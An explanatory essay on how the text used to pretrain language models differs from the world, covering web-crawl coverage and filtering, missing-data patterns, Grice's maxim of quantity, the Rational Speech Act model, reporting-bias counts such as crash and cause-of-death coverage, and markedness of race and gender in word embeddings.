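# Gaps and unstated assumptions in the human-written text that trains language models

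## How the written record comes to differ from the world

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It first learns to do this from a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, by predicting each next word or word piece (a "token"). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens that anyone can inspect. They drew it from a pool of over 9 trillion tokens containing web pages, scientific PDFs, program code, mathematics and Wikipedia. Such openness is unusual. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) complain in *What's In My Big Data?* that builders typically publish how they made a corpus but not what is in it.

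People wrote most of the training text for other people, who already knew a great deal. A gap here means any systematic difference between what the text contains and either the world or what someone uses the model for.

Most of the web text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that fetches web pages roughly once a month and gives the copies away. Its latest crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts the whole archive at more than 250 billion pages over 18 years. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) lists the best-known open corpora (C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama) as derived from Common Crawl, along with the web portions of the training data for GPT and Llama.

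Common Crawl's archive is a non-random sample of the web. The crawler works from a list of addresses found in earlier crawls, ranked by how central each site is in the network of links. It returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. It also truncates files longer than a set limit, which was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, according to an erratum (Common Crawl, 2026).

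### What next-word training fits

Pretraining treats a text $w$ as a chain of predictions,

$$p(w) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where each token $w_t$ depends on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model so as to minimise its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the process that produced the text. So a model that does this job perfectly reproduces the distribution of strings in its corpus. Events enter only through what people wrote about them.

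Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the point with a biased coin. A model's probability of completing a sentence with "heads" equals the coin's real chance of heads only if the training text consists of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the outcomes occurred. Some invented numbers show what happens otherwise. Say the coin lands heads 60 times in 100, and onlookers write down every tail but only half of the heads. Then 30 heads and 40 tails reach the page, and an ideal model gives heads a probability of 43%. In general,

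$$\text{odds in the text} = \text{odds in the world} \times \frac{r_H}{r_T},$$

where $r_H$ and $r_T$ are the shares of heads and tails that someone records. The model has made no error here: it has learned exactly what it had to learn. Statisticians would call this selection bias. In the notation of *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), a model in this position learns $P(Y \mid X, S)$ and not $P(Y \mid X)$, with $S$ standing for whatever causes a sample to enter the dataset.

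### From an event to a line in the corpus

Writing something down is only the first of several hurdles. A product keeps track of them:

$$\text{expected mentions} = n \times r \times s \times f$$

Here $n$ is how often a thing happens, and the reporting rate $r$ is the probability that someone writes it down when it does. The probability that the resulting text survives and a crawler captures it is $s$, and the probability that the captured text passes the builders' filters is $f$. Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so they can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent.

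The written record leaves some things out and covers others at great length, as when one war produces millions of pages. It also mentions things that never happened, because it includes novels, jokes and mistakes.

The reporting rate is the least visible of the four, because measuring it requires a separate count of what happened. It also varies enormously. People tend to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary, which is known as reporting bias. For this reason, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) warns that how often events are described is not a reliable guide to how often they happen.

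For *When Online Content Disappears*, Pew Research Center sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2023 and tried to open each one in October 2023. A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Common Crawl had already captured every page in the sample, so these figures don't measure loss from training data. They show how quickly pages disappear, and therefore how much a crawler misses by arriving late. Pew also followed nearly 5 million tweets for up to three months. About 18% disappeared from public view, half of them within six days of posting, and a monthly crawl would miss most tweets that disappear that quickly.

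How much of what is still standing does a crawler collect? This looks unanswerable, since nobody has a list of the pages it missed. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, get at it by comparing a crawler with itself. They took 15 half-yearly crawls of German university websites and asked, for each pair, what share of the addresses in one crawl turned up in the other. To turn up again after a time $\Delta t$, an address has to still exist, with probability $\alpha^{\Delta t}$, and the crawler has to pick it up again, with probability $c$. The expected overlap is therefore

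$$g(\Delta t) = c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}.$$

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly persistence $\alpha$, and its value at $\Delta t = 0$ gives the coverage $c$. The fit yields $\alpha \approx 0.73$ and $c \approx 0.46$, so about a quarter of the addresses disappeared each year, and each crawl caught a bit under half of what it could have.

The denominator includes only pages the crawler could have caught, so it leaves out those beyond the crawler's reach. The model also assumes that the crawler samples evenly, but real crawlers keep returning to well-linked pages, which increases the overlap and probably makes the coverage estimate too high. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano had to drop the even-sampling assumption for Common Crawl. Their data, which count whole domains rather than single pages, fit a mixture of a permanent core that every crawl captures, about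 40% of the domain population, and a shell of domains that come and go. Any single crawl therefore over-represents the core. Most of a captured domain's pages may still be missing.

The next step is filtering. *FLUX* (2026) reports that filtering part of the March 2025 crawl reduced about 425 billion tokens to 37.6 billion, or 8.84%, before any duplicates were removed. Most of the loss came from language identification, which discards pages in unwanted languages and removed 81% of the tokens. If people have recorded a fact only in one of those languages, $f$ is close to zero for that fact, however carefully they recorded it.

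It is safer to read $f$ as the average number of copies that end up in the training mix. Strictly, $f$ is not a probability, because builders make copies as well as delete them. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact duplicates cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, so a notice posted on a thousand sites counted once afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues repeated text that they rated highly. In one of their illustrations, the bottom 40% of pages by quality score is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

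A count in the finished corpus reflects only the product of these factors. Suppose one thing happens a million times and people record one case in 100,000, while another happens ten times and people record every case. Both leave ten reports. If crawlers and filters keep the same share of each, counting can't distinguish the common thing from the rare one. When the reports come from similar sources, $s$ and $f$ cancel in the ratio of the two counts, but the reporting rates remain, and separating them from the frequencies requires evidence from outside the text.

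### Distortion, omission and unstated assumption

A distortion is a gap in which something appears in the text but at the wrong frequency. In the stock example, most bananas people eat are yellow, yet *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", because writers mainly name the colour when it is unexpected. Wagner and Abend cite tests in which language models picked up the same bias towards green.

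An omission is something that the written record leaves out entirely or almost entirely. The minutes of a meeting, for example, do not mention that everyone there was breathing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses breathing as an example of an event that happens constantly but is rarely worth communicating. Omission is a matter of degree. Plenty of text discusses breathing in medicine or yoga, but hardly anyone writes that a particular person breathed on a particular afternoon.

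An unstated assumption is something a text depends on but the writer leaves out, expecting the reader to supply it. For example, a shopkeeper who puts a card on the door with the words "Back at 2" means 2 p.m. today, local time. Passers-by fill this in without noticing because they are standing there. Someone who finds the same words in a text file can't see the door or the street and doesn't know the day. But because the text makes sense only if the assumption holds, a reader or a model has some evidence from which to infer it, which a bare omission doesn't provide.

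### Where a gap arises

The same wrong answer from a model can have quite different origins, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Sometimes the gap is in the human record because nobody wrote the thing down. In that case $r$ is zero or close to it, and better crawling will not help. Filling the gap requires new text or another kind of evidence.

In other cases, the text exists but dataset builders leave it out. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined US school newspapers and found that the usual standards for good text, such as Wikipedia, newswire and books, favour writing from larger schools in wealthier, educated, urban areas. A filter built on those standards would drop more of the articles from other schools. Choices about what to crawl also exclude text, and they are harder to undo because no later filter can restore a page that the crawler never fetched.

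A model can also fail to learn text that is in its corpus. From outside, this looks like a gap in the data, but it isn't one. The Olmo 3 training mix includes the English Wikipedia, yet the flagship model of the family, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scores 30.9 out of 100 on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. The other models in the same comparison score between 26.7 and 37.2. These scores only suggest a failure to learn, because the comparison doesn't show that the answers to the missed questions were all in the text.

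If a model lacks a fact and its training corpus is open, researchers can check where the fact was lost. Elazar and colleagues built tools that count and search strings across more than 35 terabytes of text. If the fact turns up in the corpus, the model failed to learn it. If it turns up only in the raw crawl, a filter removed it, and if it turns up only on the live web, the crawler missed it. If it turns up nowhere, researchers can't tell whether nobody wrote it down or the page disappeared before a crawler reached it. String search also misses paraphrases, so an empty result is weaker evidence than a hit. Outsiders can't run these checks on closed corpora.

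### Loss that depends on what is lost

A corpus can lose text and still keep roughly the same proportions. If a crawler kept a random tenth of everything, the main effect on proportions would be that the rarest things might drop out. Statisticians call data lost this way "missing completely at random". *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) contrasts it with two worse cases, using translation as the example. If a translator skips sentences that are hard to translate, the loss depends on the original sentences, which are still available. These data are "missing at random" (an unhelpful name, since the loss has a pattern). If the translator instead translates a sentence and then deletes the result because of how it came out, the loss depends on the deleted text itself, and the data are "missing not at random".

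In the middle case, an analyst can correct for the losses by weighting the text that survives. Pew found that nearly half of the tweets in Turkish disappeared by the end of the tracking period, compared with 18% overall. Counting each surviving Turkish tweet as just under two tweets can restore the proportion between languages. But this assumes that the lost Turkish tweets resembled the surviving ones. If people deleted them, or the platform suspended the accounts, because of what the tweets said, the weighting corrects the number of Turkish tweets but misrepresents their content.

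When data are missing not at random, the weights needed to correct for the gaps cannot be estimated from the surviving text alone. If 40 of 100 attempts at a difficult cake fail, and home bakers post 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures, the web will hold 54 successes and 4 failures, a failure rate of 7%. With a hundred times as many attempts, the counts would be 5,400 and 400, and the rate would still be 7%. A cake that fails 7% of the time, made by bakers who post every result, would leave the same proportions. Because the two cases produce the same text, no method that looks only at the text can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires finding out how often people post their failures, by asking them or watching them bake. Many omissions in human writing are of this sort, since the reason for leaving something out (it was obvious, it was embarrassing, it did not work) tends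 to lie in the thing itself.

### Training after pretraining

The models people use are trained further after pretraining, and developers can write or generate text specifically for these later stages. After the main corpus, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further mix of 100 billion tokens, about 58% of it synthetic by their own labels: mathematics problems with worked solutions, question-and-answer sets, and long "thinking traces" of intermediate reasoning. They then trained it on example conversations and with reinforcement learning. These last stages change what the model is trained to do, as well as the data. In Wagner and Abend's coin example, a model rewarded for correct guesses should say "heads" every time, whatever the proportion of heads in the corpus.

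So a finished model may not have every gap found in its pretraining text, and some of its faults may come from other sources. Purpose-made data can also carry over gaps from earlier text. For one of the mathematics sets in that mix, the Olmo team had another language model, Qwen3, rewrite existing web pages, and Qwen3 had itself learned from a corpus with gaps.

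## Why people leave out the obvious

Reporting bias arises largely because people leave out ordinary things that their listeners and readers already know. The philosopher H. P. Grice described this habit in lectures at Harvard in 1967.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats talk as a joint activity with a purpose, much like mending a car together. Under his Cooperative Principle, each participant contributes whatever that purpose requires at the current stage. More specific maxims fall into four categories: quantity, quality (try to say what is true), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). The category of quantity has two:

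1. "Make your contribution as informative as is required", given what the conversation is for at that point.
2. "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required."

A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, and would be equally puzzled by two or six.

Grice's second maxim of quantity, to give no more information than is needed, seems to keep people from stating the obvious. Grice had doubts about this maxim, because he thought too much information might only waste time and the maxim of relevance might already rule it out. Stating the obvious often breaks the first maxim anyway, which is to give as much information as is needed. Rudinger (2017), in *Bias in Text*, imagines someone who answers "What are you doing?" with "Breathing, and occasionally blinking". The answer is true, but the person who asked learns nothing from it.

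Stating the obvious can also mislead, because listeners look for a reason behind it. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Nearly everyone who works in a bank has stayed out of prison, but mentioning it suggests that this friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. So a writer can't add ordinary facts just for completeness, because readers would take each one as a hint. When an ordinary fact does appear in writing, somebody often had a reason to doubt it, so even the explicit mentions are a skewed sample.

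Grice was writing about conversation. He concedes that one basis he considered for the maxims, a kind of contract between speakers, fits quarrels and letters poorly. Most web pages are even less like his example of two people repairing a car together. Their writers can't see who is reading, so they guess what readers know and leave out whatever they think everyone knows.

### The Rational Speech Act model

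Grice gives no way to calculate how often a speaker will leave something out. The Rational Speech Act model does. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a speaker who wants to inform a listener without wasting effort. To choose her words, she imagines a "literal listener", who already has beliefs $P(w)$ about which state of the world $w$ is likely. On hearing an utterance $u$, this listener rules out every state in which $u$ is false and changes nothing else:

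$$P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u) = P(w \mid u \text{ is true}).$$

The speaker knows the actual state. In the version that Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out, she picks an utterance with probability

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\big).$$

The logarithm measures how informative the utterance is. It is zero if the listener ends up certain of the truth and very negative if the listener thinks the truth unlikely. The cost represents effort, such as the number of words. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favors the utterance with the highest score. At $\alpha = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\alpha$ is large she almost always chooses that utterance.

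Suppose a commuter's train is on time on 95% of days and late on the rest, and her colleagues know this (the figures are invented). She can say "I came by train", or she can add a few words about whether it was on time, with a penalty of 1 for the extra effort. On a punctual day, the short sentence leaves the literal listener 95% sure that the train was on time, so it scores $\ln 0.95 = -0.05$. The longer one leaves no doubt, so it scores $0 - 1 = -1$. With $\alpha = 1$, she adds the detail on 28% of punctual days. On a late day, the short sentence leaves the listener only 5% sure that the train was late and scores $-3$, so she adds the detail 88% of the time.

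For an outcome with prior probability $p$ and a cost of $c$, the odds that she mentions it are

$$\left(\frac{e^{-c}}{p}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The more expected an outcome is, the lower the odds that she mentions it. Over 1,000 journeys she would mention about 265 punctual trains and 44 late ones. That ratio of 6 to 1 over-represents late trains, since the true ratio is 19 to 1. As long as $\alpha = 1$ and both details take the same effort to mention, the more common outcome always gets more mentions. A stricter speaker can reverse this. With $\alpha = 4$, she mentions 21 punctual trains and 50 late ones.

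Her colleagues lose very little by this. The model's "pragmatic listener" works backwards from the speaker's habits:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w).$$

If a traveler says only that she came by train, her listeners can infer that she would probably have mentioned a delay, and their confidence that the train was on time rises from 95% to 99%. But anyone who only counts what she says about punctuality will draw the wrong conclusion. Rudinger similarly argues that machines that learn about the world from text also need to account for the rules by which people decide what to say.

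The speaker leaves out the punctual train because she assumes that her listener already expects it, and all of these results depend on that assumption. Degen notes that versions of the model differ on whether the literal listener has such uneven expectations. If the listener thinks both outcomes equally likely, the speaker mentions each 42% of the time and the bias disappears. This seems right for a visitor who knows nothing about the trains, and it suggests that what people leave out depends on their audience.

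The evidence for the model comes mostly from small games. In an early experiment described by Goodman and Frank, people saw a few geometric shapes and distributed $100 in bets over what a speaker would say, or over which shape a speaker meant. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Most later work has tested how listeners interpret words, and less is known about what speakers choose to say. Speakers also tend to give more detail than is necessary under the model, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would do. Degen reports preliminary evidence that prior beliefs affect how people interpret "some" less than the model predicts. The model therefore explains how sensible speakers could leave out what is expected, but counts are needed to measure the size of the effect in real writing.

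### Body parts, breathing and murder

Gordon and Van Durme (2013) made such counts in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote for researchers who built databases of general knowledge by extracting statements from text, and who often assumed that frequent statements were true or typical. That assumption could lead to serious errors. Cyc, a large knowledge base built mostly by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it included from that period was.

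They used Google's table of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. For body parts, they counted phrases such as "his head" or "my spleen". They also counted how often KNEXT, a program that turns parsed sentences into general claims, produced a matching claim such as "A person may have a spleen". KNEXT's claims came from other text, including newswire, books, Wikipedia and blogs.

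| Word or phrase | Count in web text | Times KNEXT derived the claim |
|---|---|---|
| head | 18,907,427 | 1,004,300 |
| eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| liver | 246,937 | 9,452 |
| spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| gallbladder | 17,419 | 991 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Heads appear in text 400 times as often as spleens, though almost everyone has one of each. Murder appears about four times as often as breathing. In the output of KNEXT, a system that extracts knowledge from text, breathing appears more often than murder. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this partly to KNEXT's filters, which discard claims about murder that don't mention a victim. So the numbers depend on how one counts as well as on what people write.

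Writers also mention winning more often than losing. Most races have more losers than winners, but "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. The neutral phrases "entered the race" and "ran in the race" together occur only 22,512 times. Winning an Academy Award is mentioned more than three times as often as being nominated for one (15,098 against 4,551).

Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to two pressures on speakers, to be informative and to be interesting. Only the first comes from Grice. They then offer five hypotheses:

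1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a statement. They mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, and seldom a yellow pencil or a man with two.
2. People report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire gives the number of people killed and homes destroyed, but probably not the number of chipmunks.
3. People leave out trivial things even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
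4. The bias varies with genre. Sports pages report games at a rate that business papers do not, and an encyclopaedia differs from a novel.
5. Some knowledge that readers need almost never appears as a statement, because people learn it before they can talk or as part of learning the language. Solid objects keep their shape, for example, and nobody can be in two places at once.

The first three hypotheses can have opposing effects, as mentions of hair colour show. Brown hair is very common, yet "brown hair" appears 594,997 times in the web text and "red hair" only 382,989 times, because people describing someone's looks care about hair colour whatever it is. Red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would suggest. If only the first hypothesis applied, writers would be expected to leave out brown hair altogether in places where most people have it.

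Rudinger adds to the fourth hypothesis that writers assume different audiences know different things. A fact too obvious to state in a newspaper may need explaining in a children's book or an anatomy textbook, so the mix of genres in a corpus affects which obvious facts it contains.

Gordon and Van Durme present these as hypotheses with examples. They say a full model of reporting bias would require real-world frequencies for many kinds of properties and events, which they did not have.

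### Car crashes and plane crashes

For crashes, they did have an outside count, from 2006 US transport statistics, which they compared with how often phrases such as "car crash" or "car accident" appear in the web text. The last column shows mentions divided by crashes.

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes (US, 2006) | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 |
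| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The statistics show about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but the text has only about three mentions of a car crash for every mention of a plane crash. Motorcycles crash most often per mile, yet they get the fewest mentions.

The figures in the last column are meaningful only relative to each other. The crashes counted are those of one country in one year, while the text may describe real or fictional crashes from anywhere and any period, some of them many times. A corpus twice the size would also double every figure. Taking the ratio between two rows cancels out anything that inflates both equally. By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and a motorcycle crash about 6.6 times as many.

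The ratio of 18,000 may be too high. Newspapers report plane crashes on other continents but rarely car crashes there, so the mentions of plane crashes probably cover more than the 83 crashes counted. That number also looks low for a country with so many private light aircraft, although Gordon and Van Durme counted any event in which a plane was damaged. If it covers only commercial flights and the true total is twenty times higher, the ratio falls to about 900. The search phrases will also have missed many mentions of car crashes. Someone who writes "I had an accident on the way to work" leaves out the car because readers will assume one. Corrections like these could reduce the ratio by a factor of ten or a hundred, but they probably wouldn't remove the whole effect.

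### Causes of death in the news

News coverage and causes of death are both well recorded, which makes them useful to compare. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) takes 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023 and compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of the articles mentioning any of them in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The pattern was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics.

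In 2018 Owen Shen, then a student at the University of California, San Diego, compared official death records with articles in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, and with Google searches. He found that the news over-represented homicide by a factor of about 31 and terrorism by a factor of 3,900, and under-represented heart disease and kidney disease by a factor of about 10 each, according to Nieman Lab (2019). The coverage ran from 1999 to 2016, according to Public Health Post's *Death Watch*.

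The direction of these results is solid, but the terrorism ratios are unreliable. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. Had they killed 160 and the papers printed the same articles, the ratio would have been about 1,800 instead of 18,000. American papers also cover attacks abroad, while the comparison counts only American deaths. Hannah Ritchie, who worked on both comparisons for Our World in Data, addressed this objection in the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019). She replied that causes of death rank in much the same order worldwide, with terrorism at 0.06% of global deaths in 2016. Her reply supports the direction of the results but doesn't establish the size of the ratio. A ratio of 18,000 implies that terrorism took up about 12% of the coverage in 2023, which is about 200 times its share of global deaths in 2016. The years differ,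 so this is a rough check, but using global deaths instead of American ones makes the ratio about ninety times smaller.

Our World in Data gives two reasons for the mismatch between causes of death and news coverage. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. The victims of rarer events also have faces, names and stories that readers click on. Earlier research it cites found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage, so article counts are a poor guide to the trend in a cause of death.

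### The obvious and the uninteresting

Much of this is weak evidence that people leave out the *obvious*. It helps to split the reporting rate in two:

$$r = t \times d,$$

where $t$ is the probability that someone brings up a topic at all, and $d$ is the probability that, having done so, they include a particular detail. Grice's second maxim mainly concerns $d$. Choice of topic affects $t$, and people can choose a topic for many reasons that have nothing to do with what their readers already know.

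The body-part counts mostly reflect what people have reason to write about. Eyes appear 390 times as often as spleens because people see with their eyes, look into other people's and notice them in faces, while most people think about their spleen only when something goes wrong with it. Obviousness can't explain the difference, since readers can equally take for granted that a stranger has either. The news figures are similar. Readers can't guess that a particular stranger died of heart disease yesterday, so editors who leave the death out do so because they think readers won't be interested.

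To measure how much people leave out the obvious, one has to compare details that differ only in how expected they are. "Was late" and "was on time" come close, since both are about punctuality, and the first is 15 times as common. If people are on time nine times in ten, writers are about 140 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. That ratio is too high, because "was late" also matches sentences like "it was late, so we went home". KNEXT's claims avoid this problem because they are about people, and they give an even larger ratio, 31,168 to 14, but KNEXT's own filters may have contributed to it.

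The best test comes from tweets about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), by Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, sampled 2.18 billion tweets with locations, posted in the United States from March 2014 to November 2016, according to a UC Davis summary. People posted about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but posted less if the same weather came back year after year. The topic and temperature stay the same in this comparison, while people become more used to the weather.

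People quickly got used to unusual temperatures. Climate Central (2019), which applied the findings of Moore and colleagues to that year's winter, describes the baseline for "normal" as a weighted average of the temperatures people experienced between two and eight years earlier. When Moore and colleagues measured the sentiment of the tweets, they found that extreme temperatures still made people just as negative. People posted less because they no longer thought the weather worth mentioning, even though they still disliked it. Expectation alone can therefore lower how often people report something, even when they still care about it.

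This study covers one topic on one platform, so its figures can't be applied to a whole corpus. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the overall mismatch between text and the world comes from people's choice of topics and how much comes from what they leave out. Judging by the cases above, the most extreme ratios (terrorism, plane crashes) come more from the choice of topic, while leaving out the obvious has a clearer but probably smaller effect within a topic.

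An uneven choice of topics distorts a learner's comparisons between topics, such as plane crashes and car crashes, but does less harm to questions within one topic. A corpus that rarely mentions spleens still contains sentences that presuppose everybody has one, and hardly any that deny it. When writers leave out expected details, they distort the picture within a topic. Someone who collects every sentence about the colour of bananas or the punctuality of trains will still misjudge how many bananas are yellow or how many trains run on time.

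### Where text does track the world

Some facts get into text without anyone deciding to report them. Rudinger describes a test by Caliskan and colleagues that used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large corpus. For a set of occupations, such as mechanic and hairdresser, they measured whether each one's vector was closer to words like "woman" or to words like "man". The results correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. Caliskan and colleagues found that text also reflected how first names divide between men and women.

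A likely reason is that English grammar forces the choice. A writer who refers back to a mechanic will usually write "he" or "she", whether or not the mechanic's sex matters, so the reporting rate is about the same for both. Writers should mention an optional label, as in "female mechanic", more often when it is unusual, as with the late train. The correlation also depends on which mechanics people write about, and it can be high even if the text exaggerates every difference.

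Counts in text can also help to separate truth from error. From the same collection, KNEXT produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Gordon and Van Durme cite an evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims in which judges preferred claims that the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made no difference. A second occurrence makes it less likely that a claim came from a parsing mistake or a single odd sentence. After many occurrences, another one mostly shows that people like talking about the subject.

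For some purposes, the frequencies in text are the right ones to learn. Analysing a sentence depends on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, not on how often cats meow. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the bias towards interesting facts may even help with reasoning. A system told that John is a person could conclude that he has skin cells, which is certain but almost never useful. If it learned from what people bother to write, it would be more likely to conclude that he has a job and lives somewhere.

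## The person a text assumes when it names none

When writers describe a person, they tend to leave out whatever they regard as normal. A reporter may call one suspect "a man" and another "a Black man", though both men have a race. Linguists call such differences markedness, an idea from grammar. English marks the plural with an ending ("dogs") and leaves the singular bare ("dog"). The bare form often has both a general and a specific meaning. For example, "lion" can mean the species or the male, while "lioness" can only mean the female.

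*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces how the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took the idea beyond grammar and how the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social categories in 1982. Waugh noted that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and that American texts usually mention race when a person isn't white and leave it out when the person is.

### What an unlabelled description can reveal

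Readers fill in what the writer left out. The linguist Stephen Levinson, building on Grice's maxim of quantity, put the principle this way in 2000: "what is simply described is stereotypically exemplified". In other words, a plain description calls up the typical case, and a writer who means something else has to say so. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, quote this line and set out the possibilities in a table. For a writer who takes whiteness as the norm, it looks like this:

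| | The girl is Asian (marked situation) | The girl is white (unmarked situation) |
|---|---|---|
| With a label (marked message) | "an Asian girl" | "a white girl" |
| Without a label (unmarked message) | "a girl" | "a girl" |

The bottom row is the same in both columns, so the words "a girl" cannot reveal which girl the writer saw. At best they shift the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{Asian} \mid \text{no label})}{P(\text{white} \mid \text{no label})} = \frac{P(\text{Asian})}{P(\text{white})} \times \frac{1 - m_A}{1 - m_W},$$

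where $m_A$ and $m_W$ are the shares of Asian and white girls whose race the writer mentions. Suppose writers describe 200 Asian girls and 800 white ones, and mention race for 10% of the first group and 1% of the second (invented figures). The text then contains 20 mentions of "an Asian girl", 8 of "a white girl" and 972 of "a girl". Of those 972 girls, 180 are Asian, or 18.5%, which is hardly different from the true share of 20%.

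If a commuter nearly always mentions a late train, her colleagues can infer from her silence that the train was probably on time. But writers usually leave out race, whatever the person's race is, so a missing label is weak evidence. Levinson's principle describes how people read, and here it would lead them to infer too much. Someone who assumed every unlabelled girl was white would conclude that 2% of the girls were Asian, while counting only the labels would give 71%.

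Comparing a caption with its photograph reveals what the caption left out. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez reproduce two pictures from Flickr8k, a collection of photographs captioned by people, one with the caption "a little girl in a pink dress" and the other with "an Asian girl in a pink dress". They take the difference to mean that the first annotator thought whiteness too obvious to mention. Two captions only illustrate the idea, but counting labels over a whole collection would give $m_A$ and $m_W$ directly.

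### Words for people and words for men

A large corpus has no photographs to check the text against, so researchers look for indirect signs of whom writers have in mind. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) asked whether English speakers use words like "person" more the way they use words for men or the way they use words for women.

They used word embeddings, another name for the word vectors in the occupation test by Caliskan and colleagues. Here an algorithm gave each word a vector of 300 numbers, so that words with similar neighbours got similar vectors. Two words can end up close together without ever occurring in the same sentence. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

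$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For "scientist", it is 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

The embeddings came from Common Crawl's archive for May 2017, which holds over 630 billion words. Bailey and colleagues listed 30 words for people ("person", "humanity", "someone"), 38 for women and 36 for men. The average similarity to words for people was 0.16 for words for men and 0.14 for words for women. They then replaced the words for people with adjectives that describe what people are like, and with verbs for what people do or what happens to them. After registering their predictions, they repeated everything with GloVe, another embedding algorithm. The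 effect size $d$ gives the gap in favour of men in standard deviations, and the GloVe figures come from the paper's *Supplementary online materials*.

| Words compared with words for men and women | Number of words | $d$, original | $d$, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.465 | 0.67 |
| Common personality traits | 538 | 0.286 | 0.26 |
| Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.194 | 0.28 |
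| Verbs | 252 | 0.264 | 0.40 |

All eight results are in the same direction. They are modest compared with the $d$ of 1.24 that an earlier study of embeddings found for the association of science with men and the arts with women. The replications used the same word lists and text from the same archive, so they mainly show that the result doesn't depend on the algorithm. A separate check on biomedical research papers and clinical notes found about the same bias.

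Bailey and colleagues also predicted a lopsided pattern of stereotypes. If "man" stands in for people in general, words for men should be about equally close to "brave" and "compassionate", while words for women should be closer to traits people think of as feminine. They found this pattern in both sets of traits. The effect for women was only just significant (p = 0.039 and 0.049), but it appeared again with GloVe. The pattern was less clear for verbs, because in the replication words for men were also somewhat closer to the verbs associated with women.

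*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* reports a similar imbalance when race and gender are combined. Of the traits sorted among four groups, 59% were closest to white men and 5% to Black women. An even split would give each group 25%.

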